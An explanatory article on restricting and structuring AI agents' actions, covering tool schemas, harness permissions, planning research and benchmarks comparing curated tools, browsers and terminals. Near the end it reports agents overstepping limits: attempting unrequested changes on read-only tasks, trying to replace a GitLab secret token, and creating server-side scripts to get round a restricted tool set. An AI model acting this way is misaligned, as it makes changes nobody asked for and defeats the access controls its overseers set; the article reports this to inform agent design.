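# Restricting and structuring the actions of AI agents

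## What an agent's action set is

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, receives the result and repeats this until the task ends. A language model on its own only produces text. Actions connect that text to other systems, so the agent can read a file, query a database, send an email or refund a customer. The agent's action set is everything it can do through these connections, and whoever builds the agent determines the set, deliberately or by default.

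Some designers give an agent shell access, which lets it run arbitrary commands on a computer, usually through the program bash. Others give it only a handful of narrow actions. Many agents fall in between. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a shell and separate actions for reading, editing and searching files.

### The agent loop

In Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works*, the model writes a structured request, ordinary software carries out the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. The model never accesses the files or the database directly. The software around the model, called the harness, offers it tools, runs the calls, returns the results and applies limits. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as the model and the harness together, because the model alone does not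 determine which actions it may take, where the agent keeps its records or how it recovers from a failure.

One run of the loop goes like this:

1. The harness sends the model the task, the conversation so far and the definitions of the available tools.
2. The model replies with text, with one or more tool calls, or with both. A tool call names a tool and supplies values for its arguments.
3. The harness checks each call and runs the ones it accepts.
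4. The harness adds the results to the conversation and sends everything back to the model.
5. The cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool call, or until the harness reaches a limit on turns or spending.

OpenAI's *Function calling* describes essentially the same cycle for OpenAI's models. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives an example in which an agent is asked to fix the failing tests in a file. On its first turn, the agent runs the tests through the shell, and three fail. On the second, it reads the source file and the test file. On the third, it edits the source and reruns the tests, which all pass. It then reports the fix in a final reply that contains no tool call. If the harness had capped the agent at two turns, the run would have stopped before the edit. A turn cap therefore changes what the agent can get done, even though every individual action remains available.

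### How a tool reaches the model

A tool is an action that the harness offers to the model as a named function. Anthropic's *Define tools* lists three main fields for each definition: a name, a plain-text description of what the tool does and when to use it, and a schema. The schema specifies which arguments the tool takes and their types in a machine-readable notation, usually JSON Schema. An action defined this way has a typed interface, so software can check a call against it before anything runs.

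The provider's software writes these definitions into the system prompt, the text that precedes the conversation, so the model receives each tool as a passage of text. The definitions take up room in the model's context (the text it can read at one time), and the provider bills for them as input. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, switching tool use on adds 286 tokens (word fragments) to each request to Claude Opus 5.5, in addition to the tokens for the tools' names, descriptions and schemas.

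It also limits the information available to the model. The model receives the schema and, later, the result, but never the code behind the tool. If a refund tool also emails the customer and its description omits this, the model has no information about the email before it is sent.

Tools can come from the designer's own code or from someone else's server. Agents usually connect to tools on other people's servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to language-model agents. The harness requests a server's list of tools, receives their names, descriptions and schemas, and sends calls back in a standard form. The project's July 2026 release announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main developer kits. Downloads include automatic installations, so the figure doesn't measure the number of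 users, but it does indicate that acquiring tools this way has become common. A designer who uses MCP may not control the whole action set, because the specification allows a server's list to change over time and to differ according to the requester's permissions.

### An invented example: the refund agent

Suppose an online shop wants an agent to handle refunds. The shop's programming interface, which lets other software operate the shop, has 60 operations. Some look up orders, and others change prices, cancel deliveries or export customer lists. A refund takes five steps: find the order, read the refund policy, check that the order is eligible, issue the refund and notify the customer.

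One version of the agent has a shell and the secret key that gives software access to the shop's interface. To find an order, the model writes a command that sends a request to the interface and reads the raw reply. It can use any of the 60 operations, in any sequence and with any values. It can also write a script that refunds 300 orders in one go, or read unrelated files on the same machine if the account it runs under has access to them.

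The other version has six typed tools: `find_order`, `read_policy`, `check_eligibility`, `issue_refund`, `notify_customer` and `hand_to_employee`. The harness holds the key, and the code behind each tool makes the necessary requests to the shop. The model sees only definitions such as this one:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Pays money back for one order. Use only after check_eligibility has returned yes.",
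  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {"type": "string"},
      "amount_cents": {"type": "integer"},
      "reason": {"type": "string", "enum": ["damaged", "not_delivered", "returned"]}
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount_cents", "reason"]
  }
}
```

With this schema, software can reject a call that lacks an amount or gives "customer was upset" as the reason. It can't catch a refund of €3,500 on a €35 kettle, because both amounts are integers. The second sentence of the description is advice that the model will probably follow, but the schema doesn't enforce it.

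Suppose a customer writes that a €35 kettle arrived broken. Either agent can handle this, and the shell agent may do it in fewer turns by putting several steps into one script. If the customer then asks to redirect another parcel to a new address, the shell agent can look for the right operation among the 60, while the agent with six tools can only pass the request to an employee.

### The action set A and the open subset A(s)

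In decision theory, A denotes the action set and s the state, which is the situation at a given step. The actions available in that state form a subset, A(s) ⊆ A. In the standard model of step-by-step choice, the Markov decision process, an action a taken in state s leads to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and a policy is a rule that picks an action from A(s) in every state. In an agent, the language model serves as the policy.

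For the refund agent, the state includes the records in the shop's database as well as the conversation. A designer might decide that at the start

A(s) = {`find_order`, `read_policy`, `hand_to_employee`},

that `issue_refund` joins the set once the eligibility check has returned yes, and that it drops out again once the money has gone. A designer who sets no such conditions has A(s) = A at every step.

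Removing an action from A(s) prevents the agent from taking it in state s under any policy, including one that behaves in ways nobody foresaw. Asking the model in the prompt not to use the action leaves A(s) unchanged and only makes the model less likely to choose it.

With language models, the number of tools is a poor measure of A, because a single tool covers every call its arguments allow. The shell is the extreme case. It is one tool, typically with a command as its main argument, but that command can do anything the machine and the credentials permit. The model also has access to only part of the state. If an employee refunded the kettle by hand a minute ago, the conversation will contain no trace of it. A harness that checks the database can work out A(s) correctly where the model, going by the conversation alone, would get it wrong.

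### What exists, what the model sees and what the software will execute

A designer can limit an agent in three separate places, and confusing them leads to real mistakes.

The most basic limit on an agent's actions is which tools it has. If no tool contains code for changing prices, and the agent has no shell or other way to reach the shop's interface, it cannot change a price, however persuasive a customer's message is.

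A designer can also limit which tools the model sees. The tool catalogue is all the tools connected to an agent, whether or not the model sees them at a given step. For catalogues of thousands of tools, Anthropic offers a search tool that lets the model find and load definitions as it needs them. This saves context, but a hidden tool still works if the harness runs any well-formed call to a tool in the catalogue. The model might call it using a name from an earlier turn or a document.

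An agent's action set also depends on what the software will execute. As Guo and colleagues write of tool calls, "a proposal is not an executed action." The harness has to validate the call and pass it on, and can reject it. In Anthropic's developer kit for building agents, a rule can block a tool entirely or allow only shell commands that begin with a particular program's name. When the harness denies a call, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result, and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. The service behind the tool can also reject the call. The Model Context Protocol requires servers to validate all inputs and control access, regardless of what the harness has already checked.

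Settings with the same name can impose different limits. OpenAI's `allowed_tools` setting restricts the model to calling a subset of the listed tools, while all the definitions stay in its context. (Keeping the list unchanged is cheaper because the provider can reuse earlier processing.) In Anthropic's kit, `allowed_tools` approves the listed tools in advance, so they run without a permission prompt. Tools missing from the list remain available, subject to permission. A designer who moved from OpenAI's setting to Anthropic's and assumed the list was exhaustive would give the agent a larger action set than intended.

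### Ways to structure the actions

Besides removing actions, a designer can change their form. There are seven main ways to do so, and one agent can combine several of them:

- A larger action does several steps in one call, as when a single tool checks eligibility, issues the refund and notifies the customer.
- Typed arguments confine each call to stated kinds of value, such as a whole number of cents or a reason from a fixed list.
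- A short menu shows the model only the few tools that it is likely to need at the current step.
- A precondition is a fact that must hold before the agent may take an action, such as a positive eligibility check before a refund.
- A hierarchy divides the task into parts, and may assign each part to a sub-agent, an agent that another agent calls and that has its own instructions and tools.
- A playbook is a written procedure for a recurring task, such as a parcel lost in the post, which the agent selects and follows.
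- An enforced permission is a rule that software outside the model applies to every call, for instance that refunds above €200 need an employee's approval.

Guo and colleagues see the main trade-off in this part of the harness as flexibility versus control. Low-level tools such as a terminal are general but hard to use reliably, while high-level tools are more reliable but may restrict the agent's behaviour too much.

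### Older work on the same question

Researchers studied what a program should be able to do next long before language models existed, and four traditions bear directly on the design of agents. Classical planning searches for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal, and programs such as STRIPS specify which facts must hold before each action. Reactive robotics, which Rodney Brooks and others developed in the 1980s, replaced long plans with layers of simple behaviours that respond directly to the robot's sensors. Belief-desire-intention software agents draw on a plan library, a stock of procedures that programmers have written in advance. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a program that learns from rewards can treat a routine of many steps as one action.

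Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, connects several of these older designs to agents with tools. In the belief-desire-intention scheme, beliefs correspond to the agent's memory and its picture of the world, desires to its goals and constraints, and intentions to its current plan and queued tool calls. The correspondence is useful but imperfect, because a classical planner builds plans only from the actions on its list, while an unconstrained language model can produce a call to a tool that does not exist, or a well-formed call at the wrong moment. Nowaczyk therefore puts schema checks, narrow permissions and precondition tests between the model's proposal and its execution.

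## What restricting the actions gains and loses

One argument for a small action set is that it reduces the number of possible action sequences. If an agent chooses among b actions at each step and a task takes d steps, there are b^d possible sequences. The shop's interface has 60 operations and a refund takes five steps, so an agent with open access has 60^5 possible sequences, or about 778 million. With the six typed tools there are 6^5, or 7,776. That is 100,000 times fewer, because the tenfold reduction in choices applies at each of the five steps.

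However, b^d measures the work of a blind search, which tries sequences without estimating which are promising. A language model that reads "my kettle arrived broken" is more likely to choose the operation for finding an order than the one for exporting customer lists, so b^d describes its work only loosely.

### Search with prior knowledge

*Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues, 2018) shows how much prior knowledge can reduce search. Its algorithm, Levin tree search, uses a policy that assigns a probability to every sequence of actions, and it explores short and probable sequences first. It examines at most n/π states before it reaches a goal, where π is the probability the policy assigns to a successful sequence and n is the number of states along that sequence, including the start.

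If the policy has no preference among b actions, π is 1/b^d and the limit again grows exponentially with d. If the policy instead gives the right action a probability of 90% at each of the five steps of a refund, π is 0.9^5, or about 0.59, and the search examines at most 6/0.59, or about ten, states. At 50% per step, the limit is 192. The number of available actions does not appear in the formula, but it does affect how tight the limit is. *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023) gives a lower limit that matches it up to a factor that depends on the number of actions and the depth of the search.

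On this account, a surplus tool does harm only to the extent that it takes probability away from the right one. Suppose that at each step the model gives the right tool a probability of 70%, and gives tools that the designer could remove a combined 20%. If the designer removes them and the other probabilities keep their proportions, the right tool's probability rises to 87.5%, and the chance of five right choices in a row rises from 17% to 51%. If the surplus tools had only 1%, removing them would gain about one percentage point. Experiments on catalogue size address how much probability surplus tools take in practice.

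*Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (Pendurkar and Sharon, 2026) uses a language model's own probabilities as the policy. In tests on stacking blocks, logical deduction and sorting arrays, with four models and a fixed budget of queries, the method was at least as accurate as the usual search methods. The guarantee is weaker here because the model samples only a few possible next steps, and the limit applies only to the sequences it has sampled. The search cannot find the right step if the model never samples it.

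Most agents can't search this way. The refund agent, for example, can't pay a customer, look at the result and return to the moment before the payment. Such agents can search in a simulation instead. In *PriorZero* (2026), the language model's priors guide the first move of each search, and a learned model of the environment then predicts where that move leads. According to the paper, a pretrained language model has strong priors but no lookahead specific to the environment.

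Restricting an agent's actions is still useful when the agent has prior knowledge. The robot system in *Improving Pre-Trained Vision-Language-Action Policies with Model-Based Search* (2025) uses both. It searches only action sequences sampled from a trained policy, and it favours those the policy prefers because even this reduced space may be too large for uniform random search. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Automated Planning* (2025) gives a more basic reason for restriction, which is that a language model reasons in text and can therefore propose actions that are impossible to execute. The survey calls it crucial to limit the model to executable options, often by listing them.

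### Combined actions shorten the path and widen the choice

A designer can also reduce d. A macro-operator, or macro, is a sequence of basic actions that a program treats as a single action. It shortens the path, but if the basic actions stay on the list, each macro also adds an option at every step. Take the six tools and the five-step refund, and suppose that macros cut the path to three steps:

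| Macros added | Actions per step | Steps | Sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 5 | 7,776 |
| 4 | 10 | 3 | 1,000 |
| 13 | 19 | 3 | 6,859 |
| 14 | 20 | 3 | 8,000 |
| 30 | 36 | 3 | 46,656 |

Adding four macros greatly reduces the number of sequences the blind search has to try. With fourteen macros that gain is gone, and with thirty the search has six times as many sequences to try as it had with none.

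Planning researchers studied this problem for years. Finkelstein and Markovitch, in *A Selective Macro-learning Algorithm and its Application to the NxN Sliding-Tile Puzzle*, warn that macros can severely degrade a problem solver by adding branches to its search. Their program therefore keeps only macros that lead out of states where no single move seems to bring an improvement. Selective use can help, and Botea, Enzenberger and colleagues (2005), in *Macro-FF*, reported a large reduction in search effort on complex planning benchmarks, though only where their system could infer the structure of the problem.

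Macros can also replace choices instead of adding to them. Korf's *Macro-Operators* (1985) demonstrated this on the Eight Puzzle, a three-by-three frame with eight sliding tiles and one gap. Korf's program places the tiles one at a time. For each tile, and each square where it might be, a table holds a sequence of moves that brings the tile to its goal square and leaves the earlier tiles where they were. The program looks up the tile's position, applies the stored sequence and goes on to the next tile, without searching. The table needs only 35 macros to cover all 181,440 arrangements, because its size is the sum of the possibilities for each tile, while the number of arrangements is their product.

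The table's solutions are longer than necessary. For the small Rubik's Cube, with two cubies along each edge, they average 27 moves, whereas the shortest solutions average 8.76. The method also needs a puzzle whose moves have separable effects on the individual pieces and whose rules never change. A shop is not guaranteed to meet these conditions, but Korf's distinction still applies. A single refund tool that does the work of several smaller tools reduces the number of steps the agent takes. It also reduces the agent's options if the designer removes the smaller tools, but adds an option if the designer keeps them.

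### Minton's utility problem

Extra knowledge can slow a program down even when it is correct. Steven Minton found that programs that learned from their own problem solving could become slower as they learned more, which researchers came to call the utility problem. In *Selectively Generalizing Plans for Problem-Solving*, Minton (1985) responded with MORRIS, a program that stored a fragment of a plan only if it was frequently useful or helped with a difficult part of a problem.

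A later system, PRODIGY, learned control rules, which a planner uses to decide which options to prefer or reject. *Acquiring effective search control rules* (Minton, Carbonell and colleagues, 1987) explains that a rule helps only if applying it saves more time in total than is spent testing whether it applies. If each test takes time c, and the rule applies in a fraction f of cases and saves time s when it does, the rule is worth keeping only when f × s is greater than c.

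PRODIGY monitored its rules and discarded those that took more time to apply than they saved. *Book Review* (Zito-Wolf, 1991), an assessment of Minton's book on the system, reports that PRODIGY typically kept only about 20% of its rules. With those it solved problems two to three times as fast, close to the speed it reached with hand-written rules. The b^d argument implies that if rules remove options at each step, the saving should grow exponentially with the size of the problem, but Zito-Wolf found that the published measurements did not clearly show this. He could not tell whether the testing method, the presentation of the data or PRODIGY itself was responsible.

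The same sum applies to a tool in a language model's context. Suppose that the definition of a special tool for lost parcels takes 200 tokens and that the harness sends it on each of six turns, 1,200 tokens in all. If the tool saves 3,000 tokens but only one conversation in 50 needs it, the average saving is 60 tokens. If half the conversations need it, the saving is 1,500 and the tool pays for itself. (Discounts for reused text lower the threshold.)

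### What Simon's watchmakers show

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) gives a different reason for dividing work into parts. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, each build watches of 1,000 parts, and customers keep interrupting them with phone calls. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls apart. Hora first builds units of ten parts that hold together, then joins ten of these into a larger unit, and ten of the larger units into a watch. When interrupted, Hora loses only the unit being assembled.

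Simon supposed a 1% chance of interruption with each part added. Tempus then finishes 44 watches per million attempts, while Hora finishes nine units out of ten. Simon estimated that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. The exact ratio is closer to 2,000, because Simon counted five parts per attempt for Hora, although most attempts reach all ten. Hora also makes 1,110 joins per watch, compared with 1,000 for Tempus, so Tempus is faster when there is less than about one interruption in 5,000 joins.

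The parable is a strong argument for stable intermediate results, but it does not show that having fewer options helps, since neither watchmaker chooses among options. The refund agent's equivalent of Hora's units is a saved record. If the result of the eligibility check is in the shop's database, the agent need not start over if it crashes before the payment. An agent with a shell can save its results too.

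Simon's example of a safe is closer to an agent's situation. The lock has ten dials with 100 settings each, so a blind search takes about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks faintly at its correct setting, the average falls to 500. Likewise, if a reliable signal followed every correct step of a refund, an agent with all 60 operations would need at most 5 × 60 = 300 trials. An agent with only six tools and no signal would still have 7,776 possible sequences to search. Good feedback can therefore reduce the number of attempts more than restriction does, provided that a wrong attempt does no damage. The other thing that narrows a search, according to Simon, is previous experience, and a language model gets a great deal of that from training.

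### Where to divide a task

Simon also asked where a system can safely be divided. He called a system nearly decomposable when interactions are strong within its parts and weak between them. His example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. The temperature evens out inside each room within hours, but differences between rooms last for days. During that time, one thermometer per room is enough to measure temperatures throughout the building.

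A designer can build the check for refund eligibility and the customer email separately, since the wording of the email has almost no effect on eligibility. This separation fails when the parts strongly affect each other. If refunding one item cancels a discount on the rest of the order, a tool that considers only that item will calculate the wrong amount.

Simon thought near-decomposability was common in nature, but critics doubt that it fits social life so well. *Complex systems* (2011) points out that trade unions and business lobbies influence politics without being nested parts of the state. *Simon on complexity* (2013) calls Simon's account "significantly incomplete" for social processes. A shop's customers, couriers and employees form a social system, so a designer should check that a division of it into parts is sound before relying on that division.

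Jennings (2000), in *On agent-based software engineering*, applied Simon's ideas to software agents long before agents had language models. Jennings drew on three techniques from software engineering. Decomposition splits a problem into manageable parts, abstraction keeps the relevant details and suppresses the rest, and organisation groups components and defines the relations between them. Jennings explains that decomposition and abstraction are useful because they limit what the designer has to consider at one time. This helps the designer, since a person can review six tools more thoroughly than 60 operations, but it does not necessarily help the running agent choose better.

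Jennings acknowledges that the case is qualitative, because no comparative data existed. Much of the case favours flexibility. In a factory, a fixed daily schedule stops working as soon as a machine fails, whereas agents representing the parts and machines can negotiate a new arrangement. Designers can make such agents more predictable with rigid structures and limited interactions, but Jennings concedes that these restrictions "also limit the power of the agent-based approach".

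### How errors compound

Long tasks are risky even for an agent that nearly always chooses well. If it gets each step right 98% of the time, it completes five steps without an error about 90% of the time (0.98^5) and twenty steps only about 67% of the time (0.98^20). This assumes that errors at different steps are independent and that the agent never repairs one.

Either assumption may be wrong. Errors may cluster. For example, a model might misread 2% of requests and get every step of those wrong, but get every step of the others right. Its accuracy per step would be 98%, and its success rate on whole tasks would also be 98%, however long the tasks were.

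Recovering from errors matters more. If an agent with a 2% error rate per step corrects half of its errors before they do harm, its effective error rate falls to 1%, and its chance of success over twenty steps rises from 67% to 82%. If it corrects nine errors in ten, that chance rises to 96%. A programming agent can often correct its errors, because it can rerun the tests after a bad edit. A refund agent that has paid the wrong customer cannot take the money back by calling the tool again, so its checks have to come before the payment.

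Restricting an agent's actions can help or hinder it. If one tool carries out three of the five steps in reliable code, the model makes three choices instead of five, and the success rate rises from 90% to 94%. A typed interface also helps, because the model can correct a call that is rejected. But if a tool checks eligibility and pays in one call, the model can't question the result of the check before the money is sent.

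### The formal cost of a smaller set

Let V\*(A) be the best expected result that any policy can achieve with the action set A, and let B be a subset of A. Then

V\*(B) ≤ V\*(A),

because an agent with A can follow any policy that uses only the actions in B. The two values are equal only if B still permits a policy as good as the best one under A. The six refund tools do not, for example, if customers also ask the agent to redirect parcels.

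The inequality assumes that the environment behaves the same way under both sets of actions, which may not be true when people adapt to what the agent can do. If fraudsters know that the agent cannot pay more than €200, fewer of them may try to get larger payments from it, so even a perfect agent could gain from the limit.

Apart from such cases, restriction can help only when the chooser makes mistakes or when choosing costs something. Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action, defended plans on related grounds, since they spare an agent with limited time from reconsidering every option. Write L(A) for everything a real agent loses through mistakes and the cost of choosing, so that its actual result is V\*(A) − L(A). Restricting it to B pays when

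L(A) − L(B) > V\*(A) − V\*(B).

Suppose that 10 of every 100 customer requests need an operation outside the six tools. An agent with shell access could then complete at most 100 requests, and an agent restricted to the tools at most 90. If mistakes make the shell agent fail 15 requests and the restricted agent fail 4 of its 90, they complete 85 and 86, so the restriction helps slightly. With a better model, these failures might fall to 5 and 2. The shell agent would then complete 95 requests and the restricted agent 88, so the same restriction would result in seven fewer completed requests.

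The result also depends on how the designer weighs different failures. A request that goes to an employee takes a few minutes of the employee's time, while sending the customer list to a stranger could harm the shop far more. If one of the better shell agent's five mistakes did enough damage to cancel out 20 completed requests, its score would drop from 95 to 75, and the restriction would be worthwhile again.

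## Choosing between open shell access and a fixed set of actions

A designer who writes a fixed set of tools has to predict which operations the agent will need, and the agent will fail at any task that needs an operation the designer left out. Giving the agent a shell removes the need to predict. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) describes this as a difference in defaults, since command-line programs grant full capability while MCP connectors expose only the operations that someone has declared. It rates the command line ahead on setup, speed and cost, and MCP ahead on security and governance.

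The choice depends largely on how varied the tasks are. Refund requests resemble one another, so a shop can read through old ones and list the operations they needed. Programming tasks are so varied that any such list will have gaps. The main drawback of a fixed set is lower coverage, meaning the share of required tasks that the agent can do at all with the actions it has.

The case for a fixed set of actions is stronger when a wrong action, such as a payment to the wrong customer, would do more harm. The model's familiarity with the interface favors the shell, because its training text contains decades of shell commands, whereas the shop's own tools are new to it.

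### Curated tools, a browser or a terminal

Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, compared three kinds of access on 729 tasks. The tasks covered three platforms: ServiceNow's platform for IT support, GitLab for hosting software projects, and ERPNext for company records such as invoices and sales orders. The researchers work at ServiceNow. Each task was a request in ordinary language, with no link to the right page. Software checked the platform's records afterward, or the agent's answer if the task was only to find information.

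One agent had curated tools from publicly available MCP servers: 83 for ServiceNow, 81 for GitLab and seven for ERPNext. Another clicked and typed in a browser. The third had a terminal, meaning a shell and a file system, and wrote its own requests to each platform's programming interface. The researchers ran all three agents on each of four models, with these success rates and average costs per task:

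| Model | Curated tools | Browser | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9%, $0.51 | 72.2%, $3.29 | 72.7%, $0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2%, $0.58 | 79.9%, $3.97 | 78.7%, $1.22 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 38.8%, $0.23 | 73.4%, $0.43 | 73.5%, $0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1%, $0.11 | 68.9%, $0.69 | 77.5%, $0.09 |

With every model, the terminal agent's success rate was 35 to 40 percentage points higher than that of the agent with curated tools. Given a standard error of about 1.5 points, the terminal and browser agents tied on three of the four models, but the terminal agent cost less than half as much.

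One task was to order an iPad Pro from a company catalogue. The agent with curated tools found the iPad but had no tool for ordering it, so it opened a support ticket instead and failed the task. The terminal agent at first got the quotation marks wrong in its request and tried addresses that did not exist. After seeing the error messages, it wrote the request to a file, tried other addresses and placed the order.

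### Missing operations and missing fields

The iPad case was typical of ServiceNow. The 83 tools included none for ordering from the catalogue, reading a dashboard chart or working with hardware records, and such gaps ruled out 210 of the platform's 330 tasks. Bechard and colleagues also identified the tasks that all three agents had the means to do, which gives the coverage of each tool catalogue. The scores here are for Claude Sonnet 4.6:

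| Platform | Tools | Coverage | Curated tools | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow | 83 | 36% | 11.5% | 73.6% |
| GitLab | 81 | 66% | 45.2% | 76.5% |
| ERPNext | 7 | 95% | 55.6% | 67.6% |

The success of the curated tools rises with their coverage and depends little on how many there are. ERPNext's seven tools are general operations, such as creating or updating a record, that work on every type of document. Most of ServiceNow's 83 tools are specific to one kind of record.

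Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, the curated-tool agent solved 51.6% of the 444 tasks that all three agents had the operations to complete, and the terminal agent solved 72.7%. The gap on these tasks was 21 points, compared with 40 on the whole benchmark. Overall, the terminal agent solved about 290 more tasks than the curated-tool agent, and tasks outside this subset accounted for about 196 of that difference. Missing operations therefore explain roughly two thirds of it.

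Much of the rest comes from tools that exist but do too little. A tool for creating an incident report may accept only a few fields, while the underlying API accepts dozens. If the task requires one of the missing fields, the agent cannot complete it. A designer who counts only operations will therefore overestimate coverage.

### One general tool instead of a shell

The terminal agent could send any request to the platform, and it could also run programs and store files. To separate the effects of these two advantages, Bechard and colleagues built an agent with a single typed tool, `api_call(method, path, body, query)`. Each call attaches the credentials, sends one request to the platform and returns the reply. This agent had no shell, files or documentation.

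With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it solved 73.5% of all 729 tasks at $0.15 per task, compared with 72.7% at $0.56 for the terminal agent. With Claude Opus 4.6, it solved 79.2% at $0.25, compared with 78.7% at $1.22. The differences in accuracy are within the margin of error, but the savings are large. The terminal agent was already using its shell mainly to send web requests, which made up 97.3% of its tool calls on ServiceNow with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

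These results are much stronger evidence against narrow, incomplete catalogues than against restriction in general. The `api_call` agent is heavily restricted, since it can't run a script, read a file on the machine or contact another server, but these limits didn't hurt its performance. It could still use every operation and every field of the platform's interface. That full access makes it a poor model for the refund agent, because a single `api_call` tool would restore access to all 60 of the shop's operations, including the export of customer lists.

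The researchers used the MCP servers as they found them and did not test a small catalogue of tools written for these tasks. They acknowledge that a server with complete fields could narrow the gap. ERPNext comes closest to a fair trial of a small set. On the tasks its seven tools could cover, agents using them scored between 3 and 8 points lower than agents using the terminal, depending on the model.

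A shell may be more useful on larger jobs. An agent with a shell can update dozens of records with one loop, where the `api_call` agent needs a separate call for each, and it can filter a large reply before any of it reaches the model's context. Most tasks in the benchmark took only a few requests, so they did little to test these advantages.

### What the terminal could not do, and what it did by mistake

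Shell access does not guarantee that an agent can do every task either. Ten of the ServiceNow tasks required an administrator's agent to act as another user, which depends on the browser session. The terminal agents completed none of these tasks, while the browser agents completed 95% on average.

Giving an agent both a terminal and a browser is only worthwhile if the model chooses well between them. On ServiceNow, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 55 tasks only with the terminal and 51 only with the browser. Ideal choices between the two would have solved 89.1% of tasks. An agent that had both solved 72.1%, slightly fewer than with either alone, because it used the browser even for jobs that the terminal did faster. With Claude Opus 4.6, the combined agent solved 83.0%, the best result on ServiceNow.

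Weaker models also did better with the terminal. Gemma-4-31B, a smaller open-weight model, solved 46.1% with the terminal and 23.4% with the curated tools. Qwen-3.6-27B, another such model, solved 54.5% and 31.9%. Both trailed Gemini 3.1 Pro by far more points with the terminal than with the tools, which suggests that ready-made tools spare weak models some difficult work. Here, though, the gaps in what the tools covered outweighed that benefit.

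The success rates are a poor measure of harm, because the checks tested only for the requested change. Bechard and colleagues therefore reviewed every request the agents had made to change something. On tasks that required only finding information, the terminal agents attempted a change in 9 of 465 cases and the agents with curated tools in 2 of 466. One of these tasks was to find a secret token that GitLab uses for news feeds, and three of the four models tried to replace it with a new one.

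The curated set of tools also restricted the agent less than it appeared to. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, the agent had no tool for the data it needed, so it used another tool to create a script that ran on the platform's server. That tool provided something like shell access, limited only by the agent's credentials.

Neither approach was reliable across variants of the same task. The ServiceNow tasks came in 33 types with ten variants each, such as ten different incident reports to file. With Claude Opus 4.6, the terminal agent solved 78.7% of the variants on average, but it solved all ten variants for only 40.6% of the types. The agent with curated tools did not solve all ten for any type. An organization that wants to leave a recurring job to an agent needs it to succeed on all the variants.

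### Asking questions of data

A shell also did badly in a test where a more specialised language suited the job. Braintrust, which sells software for evaluating AI systems, gave agents a set of GitHub issues and proposed code changes and asked questions such as how many open issues mention security. One agent queried a database in SQL, the standard database language, another explored the same data as files through bash, and a third had only tools for searching and reading files (Goyal, 2026, *Testing if "bash is all you need"*).

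| Agent | Accuracy | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | 100% | $0.51 | 45 s |
| Bash | 52.7% | $3.34 | 401 s |
| File tools | 63.0% | $3.89 | 126 s |

The bash agent wrote elaborate chains of commands, so its poor score did not come from a lack of skill with the shell. The test was partly responsible. Routine commands timed out because the bash software was slow on a collection of 68,000 files, and Braintrust corrected five of the questions or expected answers. Goyal writes that the gap "narrowed significantly" after these problems were fixed, so the 52.7% score understates what bash can do.

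Braintrust then gave an agent both bash and the database. The agent ran SQL queries and checked the results by searching the files. It consistently reached 100% accuracy, while the agent with only SQL was occasionally wrong. The checking roughly doubled the number of tokens used.

Like `api_call`, SQL confines the agent to one system but lets it ask almost any question within that system. A catalogue with a separate tool for each anticipated question would have covered far fewer questions, and Braintrust's result does not support such a catalogue.

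The cloud company Vercel reported the opposite experience with bash. Its internal agent d0 answers employees' questions about company data by writing SQL. According to Vercel's *We removed 80% of our agent's tools*, the old version had specialised tools for steps such as finding tables, planning queries and checking syntax. The published code lists 17 tools. The new version has two, one that runs bash commands and one that executes SQL.

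Vercel tested both versions on five queries. The old version answered four and the new one answered all five, a difference that could easily be chance. The average time fell from 274.8 to 77.4 seconds, but the averages are hard to interpret because Vercel gives about 12 steps per query for the old version and also reports that one query took 100 steps, which alone would bring the average over five queries to at least 20.

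After Vercel removed the tools, the structure remained in a directory of files that define the company's measures and explain how to calculate them and how tables connect. The new agent reads these files in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its commands can do little damage, and still sends its queries through the separate SQL tool. Vercel acknowledges that the change worked only because the files were already good documentation. It also concludes that such constraints become a liability as models improve, but five queries cannot establish such a general claim.

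### How much familiarity with the shell matters

A common argument for shells is that models know them well. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) describe this as a difference in where the model gets its knowledge of the tools: from the tool definitions with MCP, and from training with a command line.

Comparisons between a shell and a set of tools usually change both what the agent can do and the form its actions take. In *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, Shi, Pang and Li (2026) gave six models exactly the same operations, either as MCP tools or as text commands. They tested the models in three simulated environments, which covered household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. Commands scored higher in ten of the 18 pairings of model and environment, and tools scored higher in eight.

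The choice between commands and tools sometimes made a large difference. Qwen3-14B scored 56.7% with commands and 20.1% with tools on the household tasks, but did better with tools on the shopping tasks. For DeepSeek-v4-Flash, the strongest model in two of the environments, the two scores were less than four points apart in every environment. Familiarity with commands therefore does not give commands a general advantage, and a designer can only find out which form suits a given model and task by trying both.

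Evidence on cost is just as mixed. Alier Forment and colleagues had agents perform a six-operation job on a code repository, which included applying a patch and opening a request to merge it. In 13 pairs of runs with the same model and harness, MCP used between 0.43 and 29 times as many input tokens as the command line, with a median of 0.93, a result they called inconclusive. The choice of harness made a clearer difference, as the most expensive harness cost 20 times as much as the cheapest.

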